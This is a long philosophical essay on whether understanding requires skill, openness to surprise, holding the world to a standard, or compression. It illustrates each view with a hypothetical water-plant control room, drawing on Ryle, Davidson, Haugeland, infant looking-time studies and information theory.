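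Psychological research gives Ryle some support of a different kind. Drawing partly on a new analysis of data about action slips, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue that once a habit has formed, the familiar context brings the response to mind directly, whatever the person's current goal, although people can also carry out a habit while they pursue a goal. On this account, you might adjust your steps to every kerb on a habitual walk home and still go straight to your door on the day you meant to stop at the shop. Whether such a habit counts as flexible therefore depends on whether we mean adjusting to the pavement or changing the destination.

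### Defending the distinction

Tsai defends Ryle's contrast in full. On Tsai's definition, an acquired disposition is a habit if and only if its exercises are repeated, automatic and uniform. Brett gave the example of a dentist who makes a habit of washing her hands with great care, which seems to require attention. Tsai replies that her habit is starting to wash before each appointment, and that the careful washing itself need not be habitual. Similarly, someone can have a habit of playing tennis twice a week without playing in a habitual way.

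Tsai argues that habits can't be flexible, because varying an action to suit the case requires mindfulness, which habits exclude. Repetition makes a movement easier but also dulls our awareness of it, and attending to a well-established habit tends to disrupt it. Brett would presumably deny that varying an action requires mindfulness, since his walker gets round the kerb without any. Tsai also describes the project as conceptual engineering, which means proposing a better concept rather than reporting the one we have. That makes the definition useful, for instance to a coach who wants to find the responses an opponent could predict, but it doesn't show that people who call adaptive walking a habit are wrong.

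Bäckström and Gustafsson hold that skill and habit belong to different categories, and that a habit wouldn't turn into a skill by becoming more complicated. We can sensibly ask who taught the clown to trip like that, or whether it was hard to learn. The first question makes sense even if a prodigy answers "nobody taught me." If a movement is purely automatic, we ask instead when it became a habit. This explains why Ryle kept mentioning learning without claiming that every skilled person must have rehearsed. The distinction is harder to apply to Ames, because both sorts of question make sense in his case. Somebody taught him to answer the alarm, and at some point doing so became automatic.

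Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, accepts Ryle's attack on the intellectualist legend but thinks the contrast between skill and habit doesn't hold, because "automatically" has two uses. We use it to excuse a blunder, as when someone carrying a briefcase and a bag of rubbish drops the briefcase in the bin. We also use it as praise, as when a colleague never forgets to switch on the burglar alarm because he does it automatically. Ryle says that a person acting from habit doesn't exercise care. Hertzberg replies that this is a criticism only if the person needed to exercise care, and that often she is good enough not to need to.

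The point applies to the water plant. On 1,000 nights Ames didn't need to take care, so we could describe his automatic response as mastery. If a short circuit turned on the light one night while the tank was nearly empty, the same response would be a blunder, even though Ames himself hadn't changed. But Ryle can reply that people who don't need to take care may still differ in whether they could if they needed to. Carr has that ability even on nights when she doesn't need it.

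### Skill as control

Several recent philosophers have tried to explain what this readiness consists of. Fridland (2014), in *They've lost control*, argues that a theory of skill has to account for control, which she defines as whatever explains exactly how skilled performers modify, adjust and guide their actions. Control matters even where conditions seem fixed. A gymnast performs the same routine on the same beam with no opponent, but the beam's surface varies along its length and she has a slightly different wobble to overcome each time.

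Fridland criticizes philosophers on opposite sides of the debate about skill for overlooking this. Jason Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer hold that motor skill depends on knowledge of facts, including knowledge of what to do to initiate an action. They attribute the smoother movement that comes with practice to improved "motor acuity", which they compare to sharpness of perception, and they don't count this improvement as acquiring a skill. Dreyfus, who thought that people stop relying on knowledge of facts as they become expert, describes a tennis player who lets himself be moved by the tensions he feels on the court. Fridland argues that both accounts make the fine adjustments passive and mechanical, so neither can explain why they look intelligent or how they serve the player's goals. She acknowledges that Dreyfus would reject this description of his view.

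She distinguishes three kinds of control, which *How to be Skilful* sets out with examples from sport.

- Strategic control is the use of goals and plans. A tennis player who notices that her opponent's backhand is weak keeps playing to it. She may never put this to herself in words, but she could give the reason if someone stopped her and asked.
- Control of attention picks out what matters for those plans. A hockey player has to see that her teammate is badly placed before she can decide to shoot instead of passing. Training makes this largely automatic, but it still depends on what she is trying to do.
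- Motor control covers the tiny corrections that keep a movement on course, most of them too fast for conscious thought.

*How to be Skilful* objects that this scheme fits athletes better than poets, scholars or comedians, whose skill doesn't lie mainly in their movements. The objection matters for the control room, where anyone can turn the valve and the operator's skill lies in what she attends to and how she responds to what she finds. The paper also questions Fridland's claim that strategic control never becomes automatic, since a remembered instruction can guide a performer's attention without a pause for reflection.

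### One action, part habit and part skill

If control has several parts, practice may make some of them automatic and leave others open to thought. Pacherie and Mylopoulos (2021), in *Beyond automaticity*, argue that either the movements or the plans can become automatic while the other still needs thought. They borrow an example from Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris, in which an experienced journalist follows leads, interviews sources and evades meddling editors for every story, so she can choose these general steps by habit. She still has to plan how to conduct the interview, because what works on a pop star may not work on the Pope.

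Du, Krakauer and Haith (2022) locate habit at a similarly fine grain, in the intermediate computations between perceiving a situation and moving. When practice makes one of these steps automatic, the person gains speed but loses flexibility at that step. *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning*, which draws on their work, notes that overtraining often makes behaviour inflexible but saves attention and allows rapid responses. The attention saved can make a person more adaptable overall. *Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation* gives the example of an experienced driver, who can easily hold a conversation at the wheel while a learner struggles to.

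Pacherie and Mylopoulos describe a feint in which a tennis player prepares an attacking forehand and at the last moment turns it into a drop shot. Most of the stroke runs automatically. But if practice had simply chained its movements together, each triggering the next, the whole attack would follow once she had begun. They suggest that experts instead store an action as smaller units nested inside larger ones, and can intervene where one unit ends and another begins. They cite a study of ballet dancers that asked experts and novices which parts of a step belong together. The experts' answers had a clear hierarchical structure that matched the mechanics of the step, while the novices' had almost none. The study is only indirect evidence of how dancers control a step, because it tested how they represent it.

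So a stroke, or a night's work, can be habit in one respect and skill in another. Ryle could accept this, since he allowed that training contains drill. Cappuccio, Miyahara and Ilundáin-Agurruza, in *Wax On, Wax Off!*, give drill a larger role, arguing that improvisation in sport is built on automatic movements. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2021), in *Skilled Action Control*, report a proposal by John Toner and Aidan Moran to treat automaticity and control as separate scales, so that a performance can be high on both.

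### What the operators can adjust

Ames's work is highly automatic and shows little of most kinds of control. He can presumably grip harder when the valve is stiff, so his movements do adapt. But his response to the light, which is to open the valve, doesn't adapt, so on the night of the fire he would probably open it against the manager's wishes.

Boyd notices the groan, which is part of what Fridland requires, but she has no plan for her attention to serve. Carr has a plan, though on an ordinary night she may still turn the valve as automatically as Ames does. She and Ames could have the same habit, and Carr differs in that she can interrupt it.

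She might not always manage to. If Wood and colleagues are right, the light could set off the practised response on the night of the fire before Carr remembered the new instruction. It would be odd to conclude from that slip that she didn't understand what the light meant, since habit can make someone perform worse than her understanding would allow.

A person may also perform better than she understands. Pacherie and Mylopoulos explain how someone who has practised throwing a ball over several distances can throw it well over a new distance, because she has learned how changing the throw changes where the ball lands. *The Role of Information in Knowledge-How* makes a similar point about a judo throw, which has to suit opponents of different heights and weights. Neither skill requires any knowledge of mechanics.

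Suppose the switch at the plant starts to jam every few weeks. The first night this happens, Boyd doesn't know what to do and tries the relief valve, and the groaning stops. Over the following months she learns how far to turn it for a loud groan or a faint one, and corrects herself when she turns it too far. She is now like the mountaineer in that her earlier attempts modify her later ones, and she is ready for nights that differ from any she has had. She has a skill by Ryle's test, and a good deal of control over the noise.

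Boyd has grasped that the noise depends on the valve, but she may still have no idea that the pressure in the tank causes it. If a worn pump began to make a similar sound, she would reach for the valve, whereas Carr would check the gauge first.

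## Must someone who understands be able to be surprised?

Once Boyd has learned to quiet the pipes with the relief valve, a worn pump could surprise her, because she would turn the valve and the noise would continue. The pressure in the tank still couldn't surprise her, because she has no view about it, whereas Carr has one and could find out that she was wrong. Some philosophers think that being open to surprise in this way is part of understanding something, or even of being able to think. *Rational Animals* (Donald Davidson, 1982) gives the best-known argument for the second claim.

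### The coin in the pocket

Davidson asked what makes a creature rational, by which he meant able to have beliefs, desires, intentions and the like. He took a case from Norman Malcolm in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog stands barking at the oak. Malcolm thought the dog plainly believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson doubted it, partly because a belief about an oak seems to require many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and have leaves, and we have little idea how to find out whether the dog has those.

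He thought that this pointed towards a link between thought and language without establishing one. His main argument goes by way of surprise:

1. All thoughts depend on beliefs. A creature without beliefs couldn't hope for anything or intend anything.
2. Anyone who believes something could come to change their mind. If Davidson believes that he has a coin in his pocket, he may empty the pocket and find none.
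3. A believer must also be open to surprise, which takes more than a change of mind. Davidson has to notice the contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now, and so realise that his earlier belief was false.
4. To realise this is to have a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief.
5. So a creature without the concept of belief has no beliefs, and therefore no thoughts of any kind.
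6. To have the concept of belief, a creature must grasp that there is a way things are, whatever it believes about them. It can get this idea only by communicating in language.
7. So only creatures with language can think.

Davidson puts "argument" in quotation marks and admits that he doesn't know how to prove step 6. He offers an analogy instead. A person bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but not its distance, whereas someone free to move could take a second bearing and work out the distance. Davidson suggests that the idea of an objective world also needs two bearings, from two creatures who respond to the same object and talk to each other about it. He calls this triangulation.

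Step 3 is also weaker than it looks. The coin example shows that a believer can change his mind, but not that every believer must be able to notice the change. Davidson simply claims that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being subject to some surprises of this kind.

Davidson sets the requirement so high because he thinks successful behaviour proves very little. A creature may tell colours and shapes apart, learn what brings it food, and react to new stimuli as it did to old ones. He says none of this shows that it grasps the difference between what it believes and what is true. A heat-seeking missile is good at following planes. An onlooker who knew nothing about missiles might have no better explanation than that it wanted to hit one, and would be justified in saying so even though the explanation is false.

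The argument has an awkward consequence, which Davidson illustrated with an example borrowed from Donald Weiss. Arthur is an intelligent animal from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and never learns a language. He regularly heats metals in a fire and hammers them into shape, but one day he finds a metal that stays hard. He tries again more slowly, paces about, and sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agreed that Arthur must have reflective thoughts if he is surprised. But since Arthur has no language, Davidson has to conclude that he isn't really surprised. That is hard to accept, because Arthur did roughly what we would hope Carr would do.

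### From thought to understanding

Even if Davidson were right, it would follow only that anyone who thinks at all must be capable of surprise about *some* things. Ames meets that condition, since the light can surprise him even though the tank can't. To conclude that he doesn't understand the tank, we need the further premise that understanding a particular situation requires being able to be surprised by it.

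On the working description, someone who understands a situation grasps how its parts depend on one another, and so will rule out some combinations of events. Carr, for example, thinks the light can't be dark when the pressure is high unless the switch is faulty. If an operator thought that any reading could occur with any other, it is hard to see what she could have grasped about how the plant works.

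This premise requires only the ability to be surprised, which someone can have without ever being surprised, just as Ryle's glass can be brittle without ever breaking. An operator has this ability if she would notice a violation of her expectations, even if none ever occurs.

But "would notice" can mean two things. Suppose Ames believes what the manual says about the light. He would be astonished if the supervisor told him that the tank had burst while the light was dark, so in one sense the tank can surprise him. On the night itself, though, he hears the groan and doesn't connect it with anything he believes. Davidson's argument, if it works, establishes only an ability to be surprised when the facts are plain, as when you look at an empty pocket. An operator who understands her situation seems to need the more demanding ability to notice the conflict from what she can see and hear at the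 time.

### Surprise without thoughts about belief

Most of Davidson's critics have attacked the claim that believing requires the concept of belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* reports that John Searle and Michael Tye agree with him that beliefs are by nature open to revision when the evidence changes, but deny that the believer must be aware of the revision or have any concept of what is being revised. If Malcolm's dog saw the cat in the maple and ran over to it, the dog would have corrected its belief without needing to think "I was wrong about the oak."

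Peter Carruthers goes further and explains how surprise itself could work without such thoughts. He proposes a mechanism that is sensitive to conflicts between the contents of beliefs. In the case of the coin, one input is *there is a coin in my pocket* and the other is *there is no coin in my pocket*. Neither input is about anyone's beliefs. When they conflict, the mechanism releases chemicals that heighten alertness, widens the eyes, and turns attention to whatever suggested that the pocket was empty. For Carruthers, being surprised is being aware of these changes, whereas for Davidson it is being aware that one's earlier belief was false.

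Davidson could answer that Carruthers has only described being startled, which Davidson agrees might happen to a creature without beliefs. But a loud bang startles people whatever they believed beforehand, while Carruthers's mechanism depends on belief, since it reacts to an empty pocket only in someone who thought there was a coin in it.

The proposal needs to explain which of the two conflicting contents the creature keeps, since detecting a conflict doesn't settle this. A creature that kept the old one as often as the new one would learn little from emptying its pockets. A built-in tendency to trust present perception over memory would solve most of this problem, and it doesn't require a concept of belief either.

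A further question is how much a creature could do with an idea of conflict but no idea of falsehood. The paper *awareness of belief* gives the example of Tom, who thinks that it isn't raining and knows that Molly thinks it is. Davidson would say that Tom has to understand that one of them is mistaken, because he thinks nobody can be aware of beliefs without grasping that they can be true or false. Other philosophers disagree. If they are right, Tom could know that he and Molly differ without seeing that at least one of them has to be wrong.

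The concept of belief is still useful to Carr. After the night of the jammed switch, she can ask why she had been so sure of the light, and whether she is equally sure of other lights for equally poor reasons. But her reasoning on the night itself is mostly about the light and the tank. She needs the idea that a sign can fail to match what it indicates, and she can have that idea without thinking about her own beliefs.

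### Which concept of belief?

This weaker idea resembles one of three things that the philosopher Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), says Davidson might have meant by "the concept of belief". She tests each against research on children and animals.

On the most demanding reading, a creature has the concept of belief if it understands that others can have false beliefs and how they form them. Many psychologists think children understand this at about four, when they begin to pass a standard test. But two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be strange to deny that they believe anything. So on this reading creatures can have beliefs without the concept of belief. Some psychologists think infants understand false beliefs long before they can talk. If that is right, the concept doesn't depend on language, and Davidson's argument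 fails at step 6 instead of step 5.

On the least demanding reading of Davidson's condition, a creature only has to grasp that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Roskies thinks this is what Davidson had in mind, since it fits what he says about surprise and objective truth. She argues that infants and monkeys meet this condition without language, relying on experiments in which infants seem to be surprised.

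An intermediate reading requires the creature to attribute mental states to itself or others. Roskies cites experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues in which low-ranking chimpanzees approached food near a dominant animal only when the dominant couldn't see it. She grants that this doesn't show that the chimpanzees attribute *beliefs* to one another, and that attributing beliefs may require language or something like it.

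Roskies concludes that Davidson's argument persuades people because they change what they mean by "concept of belief" halfway through. It is plausible that every believer has the concept in a weak sense, and that having it in a demanding sense requires language. She also finds two faults in the triangulation analogy. First, two creatures could compare their responses to an object without speech, by acting on it together. Second, before I can triangulate with you, I must already take you to be part of the world outside my mind, so triangulation can't be how I first get the idea of such a world.

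### What infants look at

The evidence about infants comes from a method called violation of expectation. Infants tend to look longer at events that don't match their expectations, so an experimenter can show them a possible event and an impossible one and compare how long they look at each. Researchers have since adapted the method to test AI models trained on video.

In Karen Wynn's 1992 experiments, as Roskies describes them, infants as young as five months watched one toy and then a second go behind a screen. When the screen came down, it revealed either two toys or only one, and the infants looked longer when there was only one. Infants might have found a single toy more interesting, so Wynn also ran the experiment as a subtraction. Two toys were behind the screen, a hand took one away, and this time the infants looked longer when there were still two.

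An experiment published in 1985 by Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman separates surprise from novelty. Five-month-old infants watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they were bored. The experimenters then placed a box in the screen's path. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it swung through the full half-circle as if the box weren't there. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already seen the full swing many times.

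In 1999 Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer found that infants looked longer at the full swing even when there was no box, perhaps because they like to watch things move. Longer looking therefore may not mean that the infants expected the box to stop the screen, though that is the obvious reading, and a single looking-time experiment is weak evidence. Roskies herself mentions unpublished work in which the psychologist Susan Carey questions how to interpret some of the research Roskies relies on.

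Infants' actions after a surprising event are more persuasive. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy that appeared either to pass through a solid wall or to hang in the air with nothing under it. When given the toy, infants who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it on the table, while those who had seen it float tended to drop it. Each action would test the property that had seemed to fail, which is difficult to explain by a preference for moving screens.

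Roskies thinks that an infant who compares her picture of what is behind the screen with what she then sees, and trusts what she sees, already grasps in essence that beliefs can be false. This doesn't seem to follow, because the mechanism Carruthers describes makes the same comparison, and it doesn't require any grasp of beliefs. But Davidson has a problem whichever of them is right. If registering the conflict takes a concept of belief, infants have that concept before they have language. If it doesn't, surprise doesn't require the concept. He could reply that infants don't feel surprise in his sense, but he would then have to explain why every believer must be capable of his kind of surprise and not just theirs, a requirement that Searle and Tye reject.

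The link between surprise and language looks doubtful, and the link between surprise and the concept of belief looks nearly as doubtful. Both objections are compatible with the idea that a creature that never registered a mistake in its picture of the world would be badly placed to understand anything. Davidson's critics mostly keep that idea, since Searle and Tye think beliefs are by nature open to correction, and Carruthers describes how the correction might begin.

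### Red spades and black hearts

A person can have language, the concept of belief and a firm expectation, and still not notice when the expectation fails. In 1949 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman published *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an experiment in which they showed 28 students playing cards, one at a time. Most people know the colours of the suits without thinking, but some of these cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. Bruner and Postman showed each card for ten milliseconds at first, then for longer, up to a full second, until the student identified it correctly.

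The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise an ordinary card and 114 to recognise a trick one. They recognised every ordinary card once the exposure reached 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognise about one trick card in ten at a full second.

Before they recognised the trick cards, all but one of the students at some point saw a trick card as a normal one, reporting a red six of spades as the six of hearts, for example. Some compromised between red and black and described the card as brown or purple. Others became confused, sometimes to the point of distress, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like. A student could also sense that something was wrong with a card before being able to say what it was, much as Boyd did when she first heard the pipes. After a student had recognised one trick card, later ones were easier to recognise.

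Red spades are so rare that "six of hearts" was a sensible guess for students who glimpsed the card for a thirtieth of a second. But they don't seem to have experienced it as a guess. Their expectation affected what they thought they saw, so they noticed nothing that conflicted with it.

A person can't be surprised without some expectation, but a very firm expectation can also prevent surprise by making the evidence look normal. This complicates the premise that understanding requires openness to surprise. Carr's thousand correct alarms might have made her expectation that firm. If she has come to rely on the light completely, she could hear the groan and put it down to the cold, even though she knows exactly what the light indicates. Ames would also have missed the groan, but because he had no working expectation about the tank.

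### What a lack of surprise reveals

If people can fail to be surprised for such different reasons, we should be careful about what we infer from their calm. Roberto Casati and Elena Pasquinelli make this point in *How Can You Be Surprised?* (2007), where they distinguish beliefs, which can last for years, from expectations, which they take to be short-lived states that depend on what a person is doing at the time. For example, someone climbing a dark staircase is surprised when she puts her foot down for a step that isn't there, though she may never have had a belief about the number of stairs. Her expectation came with the movement of her leg and will soon be gone.

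On this view, surprise is often the first sign a person has that she was expecting anything. The distinction also explains how Ames could believe the manual and still have no expectation about the tank, because nothing he does on a given night requires one.

The answer depends largely on how strictly we use the word "expect". On a strong view, a person expects something only if some state of hers anticipates it, as when the climber's leg is set for the step. On a weak view, she expects whatever she takes for granted, meaning anything she would be surprised to find false. On the weak view, everyone in the control room expects the floor to stay solid, although nobody has thought about it. But we can't then use that expectation to explain their surprise if the floor gives way, because we have defined expecting something as being liable to surprise if it turns out false.

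Casati and Pasquinelli use their account against the philosopher Alva Noë, who had argued that ordinary people don't think vision gives them a complete, detailed picture all at once. If they did, he argued, they should be surprised that they have to keep moving their eyes to take in the details of a room, and nobody is. Casati and Pasquinelli reply that lack of surprise is too common to reveal what someone is committed to. People are unsurprised by most of what happens to them, including many things about which they have no view.

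The reply seems right, and it applies to the control room. Suppose the light stays dark while the pressure climbs, and the operator on duty looks calm. She might have known about the sticking switch and expected it to fail. She might have no expectation about the tank, like Ames, or she might have taken the groan for an ordinary noise, as the students took a red spade for a heart. We can't tell from her calm how well she understands the plant. We learn more if she is startled and goes over to the gauge, because only someone with an expectation about the pressure would react that way.

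### Holding the world to a standard

So far, understanding has required only that an agent register that something is wrong. The American philosopher John Haugeland wanted much more. In *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998), he asked what it takes for someone's thoughts to be about objects that are independent of her, so that she can be wrong about them.

Haugeland thought that merely responding to things isn't enough. *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* quotes an earlier essay in which he contrasts recognising something with responding to it. A person can misrecognise a thing, but there is no corresponding way to get a response wrong. In the earlier example, a short circuit turns on the light over a nearly empty tank, and Ames opens the valve. If he was only responding to the light, he did what he always does and got nothing wrong. We can say that he mistook an empty tank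 for a full one only if he took the light as a sign of how full the tank was.

Agreement with other people doesn't turn routine competence into understanding. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, explains that Haugeland found that neither biological nor social rules can account for telling the truth. Haugeland's reason in the social case is that some things, such as the proper way to greet someone, are whatever the community takes them to be, so the whole community can't be wrong about them. But if all the operators at a plant agreed that an unlit light meant a tank was safe, they could all be wrong, and the tank could still burst.

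*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* sets out Haugeland's own answer in detail, starting from chess. A chess player needs two sorts of skill. With "mundane" skills she can recognise a rook, move it, and see that her king is in check. With "constitutive" skills she can tell whether what happens on the board accords with the rules. If her opponent slides a rook diagonally, she sees what he has done and that it isn't a move in chess. Haugeland says illegal moves are conceivable but not possible. The player must be able to recognise one if it occurred, and must refuse to accept it as part of the game. She either finds out what went wrong and corrects it, or gives up the game.

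He thinks that our dealings with ordinary objects have the same structure. Someone sees what looks like a deer across a field, walks closer and sees a cow. The two sightings conflict only because she insists that deer don't turn into cows. Because she holds to that standard, her several close views of a cow can "gang up" on the distant view of a deer, and she concludes that she made a mistake. If she dropped the standard at the first sign of trouble, nothing she saw could count as a mistake.

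Carr does something similar when the gauge reads high, the pipes groan and the light is dark. She recognizes that the tank has one pressure, which can't be high for the gauge and low for the light, so at least one of the three signs is misleading. The gauge and the pipes both suggest that it's the light.

The last part of Haugeland's demand is that Carr must care. He had already argued that even understanding language takes a being that "gives a damn" about itself and the world. Suppose that Carr noticed the conflict, wrote "light dark, gauge high" in the log and went back to her newspaper. She would have registered a violation, which is all that Carruthers's mechanism requires. But Haugeland would say that she wasn't holding the tank to any standard, because a standard that nobody minds breaking doesn't rule anything out. Stahl and Feigenson's infants come closer to what he wants, at least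 in that they went on to investigate what had surprised them.

### Does Haugeland ask too much?

*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* approves of Haugeland's attention to general beliefs but objects to the special status he gives standards. He holds that changing the standards of chess means playing a different game, which is reasonable enough for chess but less so for cats. If we discovered that all the animals we call cats had been robots all along, Haugeland would have to say that there had never been any cats. It is more natural to say that we had been wrong about what cats are. Haugeland does allow people to revise their standards when the alternative is to give up, but he describes this as changing the game rather than learning more about the one they were already playing.

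The paper finds a worse problem with belief. Haugeland thinks that rationality is to beliefs roughly what the rules are to chess pieces. An irrational set of beliefs would then be like an illegal move, conceivable but not strictly possible. Yet almost everyone has some inconsistent beliefs.

The same goes for anyone's understanding of a place of work. Carr may believe that the gauge is always right and also remember that it read low all through one hot summer, without ever having connected the two. She still understands the tank, though a little less well than she might. If she does connect them, she will have to change her standard for how the readings should fit together, since nothing was wrong with the tank that summer. A person who could correct only the readings, and never that standard, would miss the surprises that could teach her the most.

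Understanding something also doesn't seem to require caring about the thing itself. A burglar may understand an alarm system better than its owner does and still be delighted if it fails. He does care whether his idea of the system is correct, since he will be caught if it isn't. Perhaps Haugeland needs only this kind of caring, but even that is probably not present in everyone who understands something. A bored technician who has given notice may no longer care whether her diagnosis is right, though she still understands the machine.

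Haugeland's insight can be kept as a condition of something more specific than understanding. In *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, Temple (2017) argues that a creature can have concepts without language, and uses Haugeland's theory to explain what is distinctive about human rationality. On his account, mental abilities build on one another, from representing things, to having concepts, to thinking about one's own thinking. A creature could then grasp a good deal about its surroundings without holding them to standards in Haugeland's full sense.

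A three-year-old who has seen several glasses break will be surprised by one that bounces. She may laugh, drop it again, and lose interest without wondering whether it was really glass. By Haugeland's test, she has not held the glass to any standard. But she grasped that whether a thing breaks depends on whether it is dropped, and she noticed when a dropped glass didn't break, which is more than Ames can do with the tank.

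## Is accurate expectation enough for understanding?

A person may go years without surprise because she knows what to expect, like the operator who has learned that the switch sticks after a hard frost. If understanding is just having accurate expectations, we could measure how well the operators understand the plant by checking how well their expectations match what happens there.

### Surprise in bits

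Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures how surprising an event is by its surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to it. Surprisal is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event assigned a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero, a fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of one bit, and a one-in-a-thousand event has a surprisal of about ten bits. Surprisals add, so two fair coin tosses both landing heads, which has a probability of one in four, has a surprisal of two bits.

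Suppose we want to predict whether water will gush from the relief valve when someone opens it. It will if and only if the pressure in the tank is over the limit. One model predicts from the light and the other from the pressure. Each gives its prediction a probability of 0.99.

On an ordinary alarm, the light is on and the pressure is high, so both models assign a probability of 0.99 to a gush. When the water comes, the surprisal under either model is −log₂ 0.99, or 0.0145 bits. Over 1,000 such alarms, the total is 14.5 bits for each model.

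Then the switch jams. The light is dark, the pressure is high, and a supervisor on her rounds opens the valve. Water gushes out. Under the pressure model, the surprisal is again 0.0145 bits. The light model had given this outcome a probability of 0.01, so its surprisal is −log₂ 0.01, or 6.64 bits, about as much as 458 ordinary alarms combined. The models were different all along, but the routine record didn't show it because they had made the same prediction with the same confidence every time.

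### Why better prediction allows a shorter description

An outcome's surprisal is also the ideal length of its code. Suppose the supervisor wants to send a record of what came out of the valve at each of the 1,000 alarms to head office, which already knows what the light and the pressure were. Without a model, she needs one binary digit for each alarm, or 1,000 bits. If both ends share a model that is nearly always right, she can use short codes for the outcomes it predicts and long codes for the others. No single message can take up 0.0145 of a digit, but a code for many outcomes together can come close to that on average. With either model, the record therefore shrinks from 1,000 bits to about 15.

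In Queloz and Beckmann's example, someone who reports every hour whether it is raining or dry sends 24 symbols a day. Once she and the recipient know that a cold front brings six hours of rain, she only has to report when the rain starts and any exceptions.

The recipient also needs the model, which takes up space of its own. The full length of a description is therefore

L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to state the data once the recipient has the model. The second term is the sum of the surprisals. A model compresses the data if the total is less than L(D), the length of the data on their own. The first term prevents a cheat. Anyone could bring the second term down to zero by copying the whole record into the model, but the model would then be as long as the record.

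The first term can also favour the worse model. "Water comes if the light is on" is a very short rule. Carr can't see the pressure directly, so her model has to include the switch, the gauge and how each depends on the tank. Suppose that takes 20 extra bits. After 1,000 ordinary alarms, the total description is still 20 bits longer with her model than with the light rule. Each jammed switch adds about 6.63 bits more to the light rule's total than to hers, so anyone choosing the shortest description would choose the light rule until the fourth jam.

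Queloz and Beckmann recognise the general problem. A learner ultimately wants to minimise L(D|M) + λL(M) for future data, where λ is the weight she gives to simplicity. A physicist looking for a unifying law might set λ high, and an ethnographer interested in one particular culture might set it low. But a learner has only past data, and she may pick up superficial correlations that shorten her description of the past but don't help with the future. Queloz and Beckmann recommend simplicity as a safeguard, because a complicated model is more likely to mistake accidents for patterns. This is good advice when the superficial model is the complicated one, but at the plant it is the simple one, so a higher λ would only strengthen the case for the light.

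### High surprisal with nobody surprised

Someone could calculate the 6.64 bits a week later from the light model's prediction and what came out of the valve. The figure doesn't describe anything that happened in Ames, who had a quiet night.

A person can also be astonished while her brain is minimizing surprisal. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses someone who sees a pink elephant in the middle of a room. "Pink elephant" may be the interpretation that makes the best sense of what reaches her eyes, and so keeps surprisal lowest over the long run, but she is still astonished.

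Surprisal also depends on the predictive model. The theorist in the conversation imagines four camera robots at a football ground, all built to reduce surprise. A pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. The first robot's model deals with light and solid shapes, so pink is unlikely but possible, and the robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second expects images to consist of blobs and does nothing. The third expects texture and wanders round the stadium until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth, whose model of the world is much like ours, works out that there is an elephant on the pitch and flees.

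How accurate Ames's expectations are depends on what he is supposed to predict. If he is supposed to predict what comes out of the valve, he does badly on the night of the jammed switch. If he only has to predict what happens on his panel, he has been right 1,000 times, and he is right that night too.

### Understanding as compression

Several mathematicians and computer scientists have concluded that understanding is compression. In *On the intelligibility of the universe*, Chaitin (2002) treats a theory as a computer program that calculates observations, and says that to comprehend something is to explain many facts from few assumptions. The complexity of a thing is then the size of the smallest program that calculates it. A program as long as the observations would explain nothing, because a program of that length can print even a random list.

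Wilkenfeld brought the idea into the philosophy of understanding in *Understanding as Compression* (2018). He argues that one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation. He describes a fellow student who memorised an entire logical proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one line in the middle. An experienced logician usually remembers only the main strategy and the rules of the system, and rebuilds the rest when she needs it. Just after cramming, a student might even be able to recite more facts about logic than the teacher can.

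The account compares people's understanding without setting a threshold, so it can allow for very modest understanding. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter has some understanding of why he was late home because she knows that a meeting ran long. His spouse, who has been stuck in meetings too, can also work out what probably held this one up and what mood he was in, and so understands his lateness better.

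Carr's map of the plant fits this account, because from two arrows she can work out what the light and the gauge will show in several situations without having memorised any of them. Morales Carbonell (2023) combines the two ideas in *Compressing Graphs* and proposes that what we grasp when we understand something has the form of a graph that we can compress.

### Kepler and the stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann think that compression and understanding are closely connected but not identical. Their example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets over two decades. Johannes Kepler compressed these records into three laws. A clever stenographer could also have compressed them by abbreviating recurring terms. Both would have produced a shorter text, but only Kepler's would help anyone work out where Venus will be next month.

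Their explanation is that people can compress the same data by grasping different things. Kepler found a pattern in how the planets move, and the stenographer found one in how Brahe wrote. Later, Isaac Newton found laws that explained Kepler's and also covered moons, comets and tides, so an even more compact theory accounted for far more data. Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. When someone has compressed data, we still have to ask what structure she relied on.

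If the stenographer learns his shorthand version by heart, he can recover every position that Brahe could, and from a smaller representation. Wilkenfeld's definition therefore seems to imply that the stenographer understands the planets better than Brahe did. Wilkenfeld does say that only compression of a kind that people find useful counts, and that nobody would store a proof as a pattern of symbols the way a computer might. This condition excludes the computer's method but not shorthand, which people do find useful.

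A program can turn a novel into a zip file without understanding it, which is an obvious objection to linking accurate expectation with understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that even this program has expectations of a sort, because it exploits repeated strings and common symbols. They cite work by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, who used an ordinary file compressor as a crude predictor to generate new data. The results were noisy because the compressor had picked up patterns in the symbols but nothing about the subject.

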